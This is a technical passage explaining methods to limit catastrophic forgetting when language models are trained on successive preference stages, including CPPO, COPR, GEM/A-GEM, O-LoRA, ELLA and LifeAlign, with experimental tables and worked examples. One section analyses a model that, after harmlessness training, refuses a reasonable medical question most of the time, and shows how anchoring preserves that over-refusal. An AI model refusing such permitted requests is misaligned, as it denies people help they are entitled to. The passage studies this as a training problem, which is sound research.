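The overfitting and high-variance rows are the reason to use two weights. A single weight could double both parts of the objective, as in the first row, but it could not strengthen learning while weakening retention. Responses in these two rows are probably uncommon, though. If probability and reward were independent and followed bell curves, about 84% of responses would be classed as normal.

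The learned version instead fits two weights for each response in a batch and discards them after that batch. It minimizes their squared distance from 1, plus a small term that rewards moving them in the directions listed above. Fitting the weights took about 8 seconds, compared with 400 seconds for generating the responses from a small model.

### The Reddit experiment

Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested CPPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The first stage covered a forum about relationships, and the second covered 28 other topics, such as books, travel and cooking. The summarizer was a small GPT-2 model, and a larger GPT-2 model provided the rewards. When the reward model moved to the second stage, a penalty on changes to its important parameters reduced forgetting. Its accuracy on first-stage comparisons fell from 74.4% to 72.0% with the penalty and to 69.7% without it.

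A separate 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all the human comparisons, scored the summaries. Higher scores are better, and backward transfer is measured in the same units.

| Method | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | Backward transfer | Final score, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.629 | 2.687 | −0.080 | 2.612 |
| PPO retrained on both parts | 2.629 | 2.732 | −0.061 | 2.666 |
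| PPO with elastic weight consolidation | 2.833 | 2.823 | −0.040 | 2.801 |
| PPO with a network that generates each stage's weights | 2.859 | 2.868 | −0.028 | 2.846 |
| CPPO, heuristic weights | 3.020 | 2.978 | +0.164 | 3.099 |
| CPPO, learned weights | 3.180 | 3.085 | +0.161 | 3.207 |

The second stage improved CPPO's relationship summaries, but most of CPPO's advantage over PPO on them predates that stage. With learned weights, CPPO finished 0.79 ahead of PPO on these summaries, and 0.55 of that gap already existed at the end of stage 1, when there was no earlier preference stage to forget. CPPO's summaries also had slightly less word overlap with human-written ones than PPO's did (ROUGE of 0.179 against 0.188).

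An ablation separates the effects of the two weights:

| Learning weight α | Retention weight β | Stage 1 score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | Zero (ordinary PPO) | 2.629 | −0.080 |
| Varies | Zero | 2.012 | −0.142 |
| Varies | Fixed at 1 | 2.476 | −0.051 |
| Fixed at 1 | Varies | 2.837 | +0.031 |
| Varies | Varies (heuristic) | 3.020 | +0.164 |

Varying the learning weight without a retention penalty made both learning and forgetting worse than under ordinary PPO. A retention penalty of varying strength improved both, even with a uniform learning weight. In this experiment, reweighting the learning loss was therefore no substitute for a retention term, and the term worked best when its strength varied across responses.

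The two stages were also similar, since both involved summarizing Reddit posts. This similarity matters because the penalty could cover only responses to new prompts. The idealized objective applies the penalty to prompts from the previous stage, but in the experiment the old data were assumed to be no longer available.

CPPO has done less well when the training stages differ more. In the LifeAlign experiment, it finished below plain replay. Zhang, Gui and colleagues, several of whom had worked on CPPO, later found that on three dissimilar tasks its average final score was 0.742, against 0.758 for DPO with replay. On three groups of question-and-answer forums, where the task stayed the same, CPPO came first with 0.890. They attribute the weaker result to the reward model, which has to learn from each stage in turn and performs poorly when the task changes.

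### A target that old pairs can reach

Their own method, COPR (continual optimal policy regularization), needs no reward model. It fits the language model to a target distribution over the ranked responses to each prompt. For a pair, the target probability of each response is proportional to

π_prev(y|x) · exp(A(y)/β)

where π_prev is the previous stage's model, β now has its usual role from DPO, and A(y) is positive for the preferred response and equally negative for the rejected one. This is the solution to the reward problem behind DPO, restricted to the responses in the dataset so that their probabilities add up to 1.

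DPO pushes the margin up without limit, whereas COPR sets a finite target for it. Measured against the previous model, the target margin is A(y⁺) − A(y⁻), which follows from taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two target probabilities. In the 2024 preprint, A is ½ for the preferred response and −½ for the rejected one, so the target margin is 1. In the version published in 2025, the size of A is a random number between 0 and 1 with an average of one third, so the target margin averages two thirds and never exceeds 2.

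COPR's published loss is the average squared difference between the model's log probabilities and the target's. For replayed pairs, COPR uses the target stored from the pair's own stage instead of computing a new one, so re-anchoring doesn't erase the record of what the model once learned. This requires storing only a few numbers per pair, not the old model.

This is close to the ideal weighting described earlier for replayed pairs, which is low while the margin is intact and high once it shrinks. For example, an old pair might have a stored target margin of 2, with β equal to 1 and a reference model that assigns the two responses equal probability.

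| Old pair's margin | DPO weight | Focal weight (γ = 2) | COPR's pull towards its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.091 | 0.002 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 0.154 | 0.010 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.053 | 0.64 |

The pull is zero at the target, grows quickly below it and reverses above it. Suppose we train the new pair in the running example of two conflicting pairs with DPO and apply this retention term to the old pair. The first step lowers the old margin from 2 to 1.7, the same drop as without replay. The margin stays at about 1.70 for one more step, then begins to recover. After five steps, the old margin is 1.79 and the new one is 1.23. In the earlier runs, the old margin had fallen further even though the new pair had made slightly less progress, to 1.67 with DPO replay and 1.43 with focal weighting.

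COPR also adjusts the strength of the retention term during training, separately for each earlier stage. At the start of a new stage, it measures how well the model fits the stored targets of each earlier stage and uses this as a baseline. The multiplier λ on that stage's term rises when the fit is worse than the baseline and falls when it is better. COPR divides the total loss by 1 plus the sum of the multipliers to keep its scale steady. A further supervised loss trains the model to reproduce the best response.

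Zhang, Gui and colleagues trained Llama-7B to answer questions, then to summarize Reddit posts, then to complete film reviews in a positive tone. They replayed 5% of the earlier data. Preference models and a sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Method | Last performance | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training with elastic weight consolidation | 0.736 | −0.013 |
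| RRHF (a ranking loss) with replay | 0.725 | −0.011 |
| CPPO | 0.742 | −0.031 |
| DPO with replay | 0.758 | −0.024 |
| COPR | 0.778 | −0.019 |

COPR had the best final score of the methods that didn't retrain on all the old data, but it did not forget the least. Subtracting the effect of forgetting leaves about 0.017 of its 0.020 lead over DPO with replay, which came from learning each task better in the first place. The retention result is also fragile, since COPR's backward transfer in the preprint was −0.029, worse than DPO's −0.024. The preprint describes COPR as insensitive to the amount of replay, but reports backward transfer of −0.041 with 1% of the old data and −0.019 with 10%.

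The ablation in the published paper tests the retention term more directly. Without the term, backward transfer fell to −0.056. Replacing it with ordinary replay gave −0.025, and keeping it with λ fixed at 1 gave −0.028. Anchoring old pairs to stored targets therefore prevented more forgetting than replay only when the program could adjust the strength of the anchor.

The researchers also looked for the overfitting they attribute to DPO. During replay, DPO kept widening the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses in the memory, whereas COPR kept the gap moderate. Models trained with DPO also wrote less varied text. On a measure of distinct two-word sequences, DPO with replay scored 0.42, compared with 0.66 for COPR and 0.69 for human writing. This fits their explanation, though DPO training on the new pairs could also have made the text less varied.

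*Online DPO* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, introduces OFS-DPO, which trains two identical low-rank adapters at different speeds and adds a second term to the DPO loss to govern how they learn relative to each other. The slow adapter is in effect a recent version of the fast one. For sequences of different domains, an extended version combines the fast adapters from each domain through a weighted sum of their parameters. This version preserves much of what was learned in earlier domains in the separate adapters, and relies less on the loss to do so.

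### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may keep a model near its starting point even without a retention term. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same prompts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning was on-policy, so the model learned from responses it had just sampled. The reward was only for success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

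Across dozens of settings, reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on older benchmarks hardly changed. Models given supervised training reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of their old abilities. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task, was the best predictor of forgetting. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

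In a small network that first learned to classify digits and clothing, and was then trained only to tell even digits from odd ones, the same kind of curve explained 96%. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. The digit task has many correct solutions, because any even digit is accepted for an even image. Shenfeld and colleagues could therefore calculate which correct labels required the smallest divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that forgetting depends more on the solution training reaches than on the algorithm used to reach it.

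Their theory explains why reinforcement learning tends to end up nearby. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, correct answer A 30% of the time and correct answer B 10%. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 75% for A and 25% for B. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original, 0.92. Supervised training on a dataset that always contains answer B leads to a divergence of 2.30. Under some conditions, they prove that reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward converges to the closest solution the model can represent. The proof measures the divergence of the new model from the old one, whereas the best predictor in the experiments runs in the opposite direction, so the theory and the measurements don't quite match. (The theory's direction was nearly as good a predictor in the digit network,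 explaining 93%.)

In one comparison that bears directly on preference training, they trained on science questions with four methods, which differed in whether the model sampled its own answers and whether it also learned from wrong ones. One of the methods, SimPO, is a relative of DPO without a reference model, and it used fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised training, while on-policy learning from correct answers alone preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. So comparing good responses with bad ones doesn't by itself protect a model from forgetting. DPO, as the earlier experiments used it, also trains on fixed pairs, but unlike SimPO it has a reference model that limits how far the model can move.

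Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. Supervised training caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, even when it used correct answers that the original model had written. Lowering the learning rate in supervised training reduced the forgetting, but the models then learned the new task less well, even with more passes through the data.

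They also tested reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty towards the original model. The trade-offs between learning and forgetting were similar, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. They conclude that training on the model's own samples protects earlier behaviour and that the penalty adds little. A penalty has little to correct if training already keeps the model close to where it started, but it could still help in DPO or supervised training, which pull a model towards text it might never have written.

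The finding seems to contradict a common intuition about the two directions of KL divergence. Supervised training averages over samples from the target data, and reinforcement learning averages over samples from the model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Supervised training should spread probability over everything in the target, while reinforcement learning should concentrate it on one part and leave out the rest. Chen, Razin and colleagues simulated both with simple bell curves. The intuition held when the model was a single curve. By the time the model had learned the new task to a level of 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement objective. When the model had two curves, one already on the old task, the reinforcement objective moved the spare curve to the new task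 and left the old one almost unchanged. The supervised objective drew probability away from the old curve, and its overlap fell by 0.12. The researchers argue that a language model is more like the second case because it has many separate abilities.

Fully on-policy training may not be necessary. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that supervised training forgot much less when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Preference stages might work similarly if people or a reward model ranked new responses from the current model before each pass.

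Both papers rewarded correct answers and measured the loss of general abilities. Neither trained on one set of human preferences after another, although the safety benchmarks in *Retaining by Doing* come close to measuring the loss of preferences learned earlier.

### Replies from 2026

A later paper, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), challenges how general this protection is. It studies distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's token probabilities. With the same loss and learning rate, training on the student's own responses gave no consistent protection, and in nearly every comparison the student forgot slightly less when it trained on text it had not sampled. The learning rate had a much larger effect on forgetting. With one of the two KL losses, lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting while accuracy on the new task stayed about the same.

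This conflicts with what Chen, Razin and colleagues found about lower learning rates. The kind of feedback may explain the difference. A teacher's probabilities for every token contain more information than a single example answer, so a student may still learn the task from small updates. The result suggests that some of the effect attributed to on-policy data in earlier comparisons may have come from smaller updates. Divergence may still matter, because a lower learning rate usually keeps a model closer to where it started.

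Self-distillation, in which a version of the model acts as its own teacher, can also undo the benefit of on-policy data. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compares models with the same success rate on a prompt. Of these, the model closest to the original only moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones, and keeps the original proportions within each group. A teacher that also changes those proportions increases divergence from the original without raising the success rate. The paper assumes, following *RL's Razor*, that divergence is linked to forgetting, and concludes that the model will forget more.

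*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) questions the standard practice in reinforcement learning of penalizing divergence only on prompts from the current task. That penalty can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. The paper proves that divergence on an earlier task's own prompts and responses bounds the loss of reward on that task. This doesn't contradict the correlation in *RL's Razor*, because divergence on new prompts may often rise and fall with divergence on old ones. But only divergence on old prompts comes with a guarantee, and measuring it requires those prompts and the old model's responses to them. A retention term on new prompts avoids storing old data but gives up that guarantee. The lack of a guarantee might explain why CPPO's penalty worked better on two sets of Reddit posts than on three different tasks.

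*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies models that learn a series of visual tasks and reports that the standard KL penalty had only a modest effect on forgetting. The paper argues that the penalty mainly limits how far the model moves and can't distinguish between responses that earn the same reward. Its method includes retention in the reward, so when two responses are equally successful, the one closer to earlier behaviour scores higher. Like CPPO's retention weight, this protects some responses more than others.

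### Training on everything together

If the old data are still available, developers can avoid the problem by not training in stages. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) analyses the common sequence of supervised training followed by DPO. Fernando and colleagues define the best model as the one that minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses. They prove that on some datasets, training in this sequence stays a fixed distance from that optimum, however long each stage runs.

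As in the analysis of FLOW, a point between the old and new optima can have a lower combined loss than either, but the second stage of training keeps moving the model towards the new optimum. Stopping that stage early may not be enough to reach the best compromise, because with many parameters the path between the two optima may not pass through it.

Fernando and colleagues propose to train on both objectives at once. In one version, each step picks an objective at random, with fixed probabilities that set the balance between the two. They prove that this version approaches the optimum of the weighted sum. Another version picks the objective that is currently further from its own best value, after weighting. Alternating takes little more compute than training in sequence, because each step still computes one kind of update.

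The proof concerns a supervised stage followed by a preference stage, but the reasoning also applies to two preference datasets whose best solutions differ. It gives a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict how much performance a particular training sequence will lose. In the COPR experiments, supervised training on all three tasks together scored 0.825 on the first task, compared with 0.772 when the tasks were trained in sequence. Retraining with RLHF on all the data averaged 0.786 at the end, only slightly above COPR's 0.778. On the Reddit summaries, retraining on both parts did worse than CPPO, a result that Zhang, Lei and colleagues attribute to the instability of PPO.

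Joint training needs all the old data at the same time as the new, a requirement that sequential methods try to avoid, so it isn't a direct alternative to a retention term. A retention term with replay can be seen as an approximation of joint training that uses fewer resources, with a small sample or an old model in place of the missing dataset. Joint training also assumes that the old and new preferences should both count, but a later stage is sometimes meant to replace the old ones.

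### What an anchor also preserves

An anchor to an earlier model protects its mistakes along with its good judgments. Suppose a harmlessness stage has left a model that refuses a reasonable medical question 95% of the time, and the new reward model scores a helpful answer 1 point above the refusal. The formula for the best model under a KL penalty, π_ref · exp(R/β), gives the share of helpful answers after training:

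| Strength of the penalty, β | Helpful answers, old model refused 95% of the time | Helpful answers, old model refused 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.995% |

The same penalty preserves a firm habit far more effectively than it preserves a weak one. This is useful when the habit is refusing to help with a weapon, but harmful when the new data are meant to correct the habit. The penalty can't distinguish between these cases because it depends only on how firmly the old model behaves.

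CPPO's retention weight relaxes the anchor for responses with low rewards. This works only if the current reward model still gives high scores to what the earlier stage taught. Zhang, Lei and colleagues assume that old and new reward models score old responses about equally. If a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons gives low scores to all refusals, CPPO will relax the anchor for justified refusals as well as excessive ones, and the language model will forget behaviour that the reward model no longer rewards.

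COPR has the opposite problem. If its memory contains pairs that the new stage is supposed to reverse, the model will fit them less well as it learns, and the multiplier on the retention term will rise in response. The retention term will then resist the change more strongly as the model moves away from the outdated preferences. Developers can avoid this by removing those pairs from the memory first.

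On-policy learning has a similar drawback, because it can only reinforce responses that the model produces. This keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, which protects old abilities but makes firm habits difficult to correct. If the model answers the medical question helpfully once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight responses to each prompt, the chance that any of them is helpful is about 0.8%, so most passes over that prompt would teach the model nothing. A fixed preference pair contains the helpful answer whether or not the model would have written it, so DPO can teach behaviour that on-policy training would seldom encounter.

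Strong anchoring can weaken the preferences it is meant to preserve if developers apply it while the model is first learning them. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) varied the strength of the KL penalty during safety training and then trained the models further on other data. The models with a weaker penalty had higher safety scores after the later training, as long as the divergence stayed below a limit that preserved helpfulness.

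## The case for changing the direction of an update rather than its size

Reweighting a new pair doesn't change how much margin an old pair loses for each unit the new pair gains, because that ratio depends on the two margin gradients. A retention term can improve the ratio by adding another gradient to the update. Other methods look for the part of the update that works against earlier learning, remove or shrink it, and leave the rest unchanged.

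### Removing the part that conflicts

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017, stores some examples from each earlier task. At every training step, it computes the gradient of the loss on each earlier task's stored examples. If the current task's gradient has a negative inner product with one of these gradients, a small update using the current gradient would raise the loss on that earlier task's examples. GEM then replaces the current gradient with the closest vector that has no negative inner product with any of the earlier tasks' gradients.

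To find that vector, GEM has to solve an optimization problem with one variable per earlier task. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, reduced the problem to a single formula. Their version, averaged GEM, pools all the stored examples and computes one gradient, g_ref, on a random batch from the pool. If the new gradient g has a negative inner product with g_ref, A-GEM uses

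g̃ = g − ( ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / ⟨g_ref, g_ref⟩ ) g_ref

and otherwise it leaves g alone. The formula subtracts the part of g that lies along g_ref.

If the new gradient is (−0.6, 0.8) and the old gradient is (1, 0), their inner product is −0.6, and the old gradient's inner product with itself is 1. The formula gives (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). A small step using this adjusted gradient leaves the old loss unchanged and lowers the new loss by 64% as much as a step using the original new gradient.

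With only one earlier task, GEM gives the same answer if we correct a sign error. Both papers put a minus sign in front of the matrix of old gradients, which reverses the constraint, so their equations as written would leave (−0.6, 0.8) unchanged.

These vectors have the same lengths and angle between them as the margin gradients in the running example of two conflicting pairs, so we can compare the results of one step.

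| One step, old margin at 2 and new margin at 0 | Change in old margin | Change in new margin |
|---|---|---|
| New pair only | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| DPO with replay | −0.181 | +0.429 |
| DPO with replay, after re-anchoring | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| A-GEM | 0 | +0.32 |

Replay with a weight of 0.3 on the old pair would produce exactly the A-GEM row. In this example, A-GEM is a form of replay that sets the old pair's weight at each step. The weight is just large enough to stop the old loss from rising, and zero when the gradients don't conflict. When old examples are available, changing an update's direction is more similar to reweighting its examples than it sounds.

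Replay under DPO and the focal loss both give a mastered pair too little weight to maintain its margin. A-GEM's choice of weight avoids this problem for a single old pair, because multiplying g_ref by any positive number leaves the formula's result unchanged. The pair gets the same protection at a confidence of 0.99 as at 0.5, whichever reference model is used. But the problem returns when the memory holds many pairs, because g_ref is an average of their DPO gradients. A pair at confidence 0.99 then counts for a fiftieth as much as a pair at 0.5 if the gradients of their margins are similar in length, and its margin can fall while the average loss holds steady.

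Averaging over tasks can hide damage in the same way. Suppose two earlier tasks have gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new gradient is again (−0.6, 0.8). The average old gradient is (0.5, 0.5), and its inner product with the new one is +0.1, so A-GEM makes no correction, although the step raises the first task's loss. GEM would still change the update to (0, 0.8). Chaudhry and colleagues accept this trade-off. GEM protects each task better, but it may block a step that would have lowered the average loss.

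### How well the projection works

On the rotated digits described at the start, GEM finished at 89% accuracy after five passes through each task, the same as training on all the data shuffled together. With a single pass, its backward transfer was +0.05, meaning that training on later tasks slightly improved accuracy on earlier ones. GEM allows this improvement because its constraint rules out only increases in the losses on earlier tasks.

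In GEM, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato assume that the loss is nearly linear over one step and that the stored examples represent the old task. The second assumption makes memory size important. On a sequence of image-classification tasks, GEM's final accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored examples to 65.4% with 5,120.

The projection also assumes that the model moves along the projected gradient, as in plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as RMSprop rescale each parameter's update separately, which can bring back the conflict that the projection removed. For example, (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are at right angles, but if the optimizer halves the second entry of the first vector, the result, (−1, 0.5), has an inner product of −0.5 with (1, 1).

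GEM also does little to restore an old judgment once it has degraded. It uses the old gradients mainly to limit the update, whereas replay continues to reduce the old losses. This may be one reason GEM scored below plain replay in the LifeAlign experiment.

Like COPR's retention term, projection can resist changes that developers want. If a new pair directly reverses a stored one, their gradients might be (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The projected gradient is then (0, 0), and the model learns nothing from the new pair.

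### Alignment added up over a whole run

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, extend the reasoning from one step to an entire sequence of tasks. They define the cumulative gradient alignment of an old task as

sum over all later steps of: learning rate × ⟨gradient of the old task's loss, gradient of the current task's loss⟩

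Each gradient is of the average loss over one task's training set, taken at the model's parameters just before the step. The definition uses the expected value over the randomness in the data and training. A positive total means later training mostly pushed in directions that help the old task. For example, two steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and inner products of −0.6 and +0.2 would give a total of −0.04.

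Their bound limits the expected rise in an old task's training loss to at most the negative of this alignment plus a penalty for step size. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared learning rates, and it grows with the curvature of the loss and the square of the largest possible gradient. The alignment part applies the earlier one-step interference formula at every step, and the penalty covers the terms that formula drops.

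With a constant learning rate, the penalty grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the rate decays within each task and restarts at the next, the penalty approaches a fixed amount per task. If the rate keeps decaying across tasks, the penalty shrinks as the tasks get longer.

A model can also forget in ways that don't show up on its old training examples, so the full bound on forgetting includes the gap between performance on training data and on unseen data. Zheng and colleagues control this gap through algorithmic stability, which measures how much replacing one training example changes the outcome of training. That part of the bound shrinks as the number of examples per task grows.

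In one image-classification test of the theory, a network learned 100 classes of small images, split into ten tasks, by training on the tasks in sequence with plain gradient descent. Each run was repeated with three random seeds. The decaying learning rates generally caused less forgetting than the constant one. A rate that decayed across all the tasks almost eliminated forgetting but gave the lowest final accuracy, because the network learned the later tasks poorly.

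The measured alignment doesn't fit the idea that direction alone determines forgetting. Under the constant learning rate, alignment was large and positive, especially for the earliest tasks. Alignment alone should have lowered the old losses, but this schedule generally caused the most forgetting. Step size must have outweighed alignment, unless the alignment estimates, which used at most 256 stored examples per task, were far off. Alignment tracked forgetting more closely when the learning rate decayed across tasks and the steps became very small.

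Zheng and colleagues also compared ordinary training with GEM and A-GEM. GEM had the highest accuracy and the best backward transfer under both the constant learning rate and the rate that restarted with each task, with a larger lead under the constant rate. When the rate kept decaying across tasks, all three methods forgot almost nothing and had similarly low accuracy. Correcting the direction therefore helped when the steps were large enough to learn the new tasks, but made little difference when they were tiny. The theorem covers only ordinary training, so it motivates GEM's projection but does not guarantee that it works.

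### Adapters at right angles

GEM needs old examples at every step. Orthogonal low-rank adaptation (O-LoRA), from *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023), uses earlier adapters instead. It adds a new adapter for each task, freezes the earlier ones, and trains the new one to use directions orthogonal to theirs.

An adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices, A_t B_t, where t is the number of the task. The columns of A_t span the directions available to the update. As *Towards Rehearsal-Free Multilingual ASR* (2024) sets out the method, O-LoRA adds this penalty for each earlier task i:

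sum of the squared entries of A_iᵀA_t

Each entry is the inner product of an old column with a new one, so the penalty is zero when every new column is at right angles to every old one. (Some papers swap the names of the two matrices.)

Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ELLA* that strict orthogonality discards useful overlap. They think the small components of earlier updates contain general language patterns that a related task could reuse. They add that the constraint wastes an adapter's limited capacity, and that storing every old adapter takes more space with each new task.

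The complaint about capacity seems weak for a short sequence of preference stages. A layer with 1,024 dimensions has room for 128 rank-8 adapters at right angles to one another, one per task. O-LoRA also only penalizes overlap, so a new adapter can still overlap with an old one if the new task benefits enough. The objection that the method loses useful overlap is more serious.

ELLA adds up all the earlier weight changes and multiplies this sum, entry by entry, by the new change. Its penalty is the sum of the squares of the results. Suppose earlier tasks changed one weight by 2 and another by 0.1. Changing each by 1 now adds 4 to the penalty for the first weight and only 0.01 for the second. The model can therefore reuse weights that earlier tasks barely changed. However, earlier changes of +1 and −1 to the same weight cancel out in the sum, so changing that weight again adds no penalty even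 though earlier tasks used it.

The researchers tested ELLA with T5-Large, an older language model, on three sequences of language tasks.

| Average final accuracy (%) | Standard benchmark | Long sequence | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters trained in sequence | 39.3 | 4.2 | 12.1 |
| O-LoRA | 71.6 | 65.3 | 23.1 |
| ELLA | 79.9 | 73.6 | 40.0 |
| Adapters with 2% replay | 73.3 | 73.6 | 34.0 |

ELLA beat O-LoRA by 8 to 17 points without storing old examples, which supports allowing some overlap. Simply replaying 2% of the old data matched ELLA on the long sequence. These benchmarks test whether a model can still perform earlier tasks, such as classifying text, so they don't show how well these methods preserve preferences.

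### Editing the finished update in LifeAlign

LifeAlign waits until a stage is over and then edits the whole change that the stage made to the adapter. Li and colleagues call this step short-to-long memory consolidation. It treats each of the adapter's matrices separately:

1. **Truncate the update.** Singular value decomposition splits the matrix of changes into simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The method keeps the strongest patterns until they account for at least 90% of the energy, which is the sum of the squared singular values. It discards the rest as noise.
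2. **Find the overlap with the past.** The method writes the truncated matrix as one long vector and projects it onto the span of the edited updates from all earlier stages. The projection is the part of the new update that some combination of past updates could reproduce.
3. **Shrink the overlap.** The method multiplies the projection by λ = 0.5 and leaves the remainder at full strength.
4. **Add the result to the model.** It also stores the edited update for use in later stages.

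As a small example, suppose the new update is a diagonal 2 × 2 matrix, written as its two diagonal entries, (3, 1). Its singular values are 3 and 1, with energies of 9 and 1, so the first pattern holds exactly 90% of the energy and truncation leaves (3, 0).

Suppose the only past update is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the new update is (3, 0). Their inner product is 1.8, so the overlap is 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44), and the remainder is (3, 0) − (1.08, 1.44) = (1.92, −1.44). Halving the overlap and adding the remainder gives (2.46, −0.72). Adding this to model parameters of (10, 5) gives (12.46, 4.28).

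Truncation removed a change of +1 in the second entry as noise, but the projection then introduced a change of −0.72 there. The two steps can therefore work against each other, because the projected update can contain patterns other than those truncation kept.

By the sixth stage, the past updates span at most five directions, while a single adapter matrix of 3,584 by 8 has 28,672 entries. A random update would have only about 0.02% of its squared length in that span, so shrinking a new update's overlap with past ones makes a noticeable difference only if the stages push the adapter in similar directions. That is plausible in LifeAlign, since every stage after the first also replays old examples.

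### The sensitivity tests

Li and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 while keeping the energy threshold at 0.9, and performance peaked at λ = 0.5. They then fixed λ at 0.5 and varied the threshold from 0 to 1, and performance peaked at 0.9. They say that low thresholds remove useful information and high ones let noise back in, which agrees with their equations. At a threshold of 0, the rule would allow the method to discard the entire update.

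Their explanation for λ doesn't fit the equation. They write that low values fail to preserve earlier knowledge and that high values constrain new learning too much. But the edited update is the remainder plus λ times the overlap. At λ = 1, the two parts add up to the truncated update, so the projection imposes no constraint. At λ = 0, the method removes the whole overlap, which is the strongest constraint available.

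The first half of the paper's explanation could still hold if the overlap reinforces earlier learning, because removing it would then weaken what the model already knows. The second half contradicts the published equation. A better explanation for the peak is that the overlap contains both helpful and harmful changes, so keeping half of it works better than keeping all or none.

Li and colleagues used these tests to choose the settings for their main experiments, but took the baselines' settings from earlier papers or common practice. This may have given LifeAlign an advantage. Chaudhry and colleagues had recommended a safeguard against this problem, and in their own experiments chose settings on three tasks and evaluated the methods on 17 others.

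The tests also don't separate the effect of direction from that of size. Truncation and projection both shorten the update, from a length of 3.16 to 2.56 in the small example. Shrinking the whole update by the same proportion might also have reduced forgetting, as a lower learning rate often does. A comparison with uniformly shortened updates would show how much of the benefit in the LifeAlign ablation came from the change in direction.

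### Overlap can help as well as harm

A projection onto a span includes changes that reinforce a past update as well as changes that reverse it, but Li and colleagues describe the whole projection as conflicting with past learning. Suppose the past update is (1, 0) and truncation leaves the new update unchanged. For A-GEM, suppose also that the past update is the direction that most improves the old task.

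| New update | After A-GEM | After LifeAlign's projection |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.8), partly reverses the past update | (0, 0.8) | (−0.3, 0.8) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly repeats the past update | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.8) |

A-GEM removes harmful overlap and keeps helpful overlap. LifeAlign's projection halves both, so it leaves half the damage and removes half the benefit. When replay has repaired an old judgment by moving the adapter back along a past update, the projection undoes part of that repair. O-LoRA and ELLA also ignore the sign of the overlap, because their penalties square it.

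Using the sign of the overlap wouldn't fully solve the problem, because moving further along a past update might overtrain the old task and moving back a little might do no harm. A-GEM can distinguish these cases better because it measures the old loss at the model's current parameters.

Orthogonal updates can still change a layer's output on old inputs. Suppose an old adapter responds to the first number in a layer's input and changes the first number in the layer's output, while a new adapter responds to the same input number but changes the second output number. The two weight changes are exactly orthogonal. But for an old input of (1, 0), a new adapter of strength 1 shifts the layer's output by (0, 1), and later layers may turn that shift into a different answer.

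Making the adapters respond to different input directions protects more old inputs, but not all of them. If the new adapter responds only to the second input number, it leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged but still changes the output for an old input of (1, 0.5). LifeAlign has a further problem because it edits the adapter's two matrices separately, while the model uses their product. If a new adapter consisted entirely of overlap, halving both matrices would reduce its effect to a quarter.

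Methods that rely on old gradients are limited when the old and new gradients barely conflict. In the Llama experiment, the average gradients of the two preference datasets were nearly at right angles, so a projection based on those averages would have removed very little of the update.

### What each method has to store

The following estimates are for one weight matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 with adapters of rank 8, during a sixth stage of training.

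| Method | Numbers stored for one weight matrix | Growth with each stage | Old examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 81,920, during training only | 16,384 | Needed |
| A-GEM | 16,384, during training only | None | Needed |
| O-LoRA | 40,960 | 8,192 | Not needed |
| ELLA | 1,048,576 | None | Not needed |
| LifeAlign's consolidation | 81,920 | 16,384 | Not needed |

Das Biswas and colleagues report a very different storage comparison, with 31.46 MB for O-LoRA and 4.19 MB for ELLA. The ELLA figure is exactly the size of one 1,024-by-1,024 matrix of 32-bit numbers, but the method needs one for every weight matrix that has an adapter. On that basis, ELLA's running sum takes less space than saving each task's complete rank-8 adapters only after 64 tasks. Developers who have kept the original model could avoid storing the sum by subtracting the original weights from the current ones.

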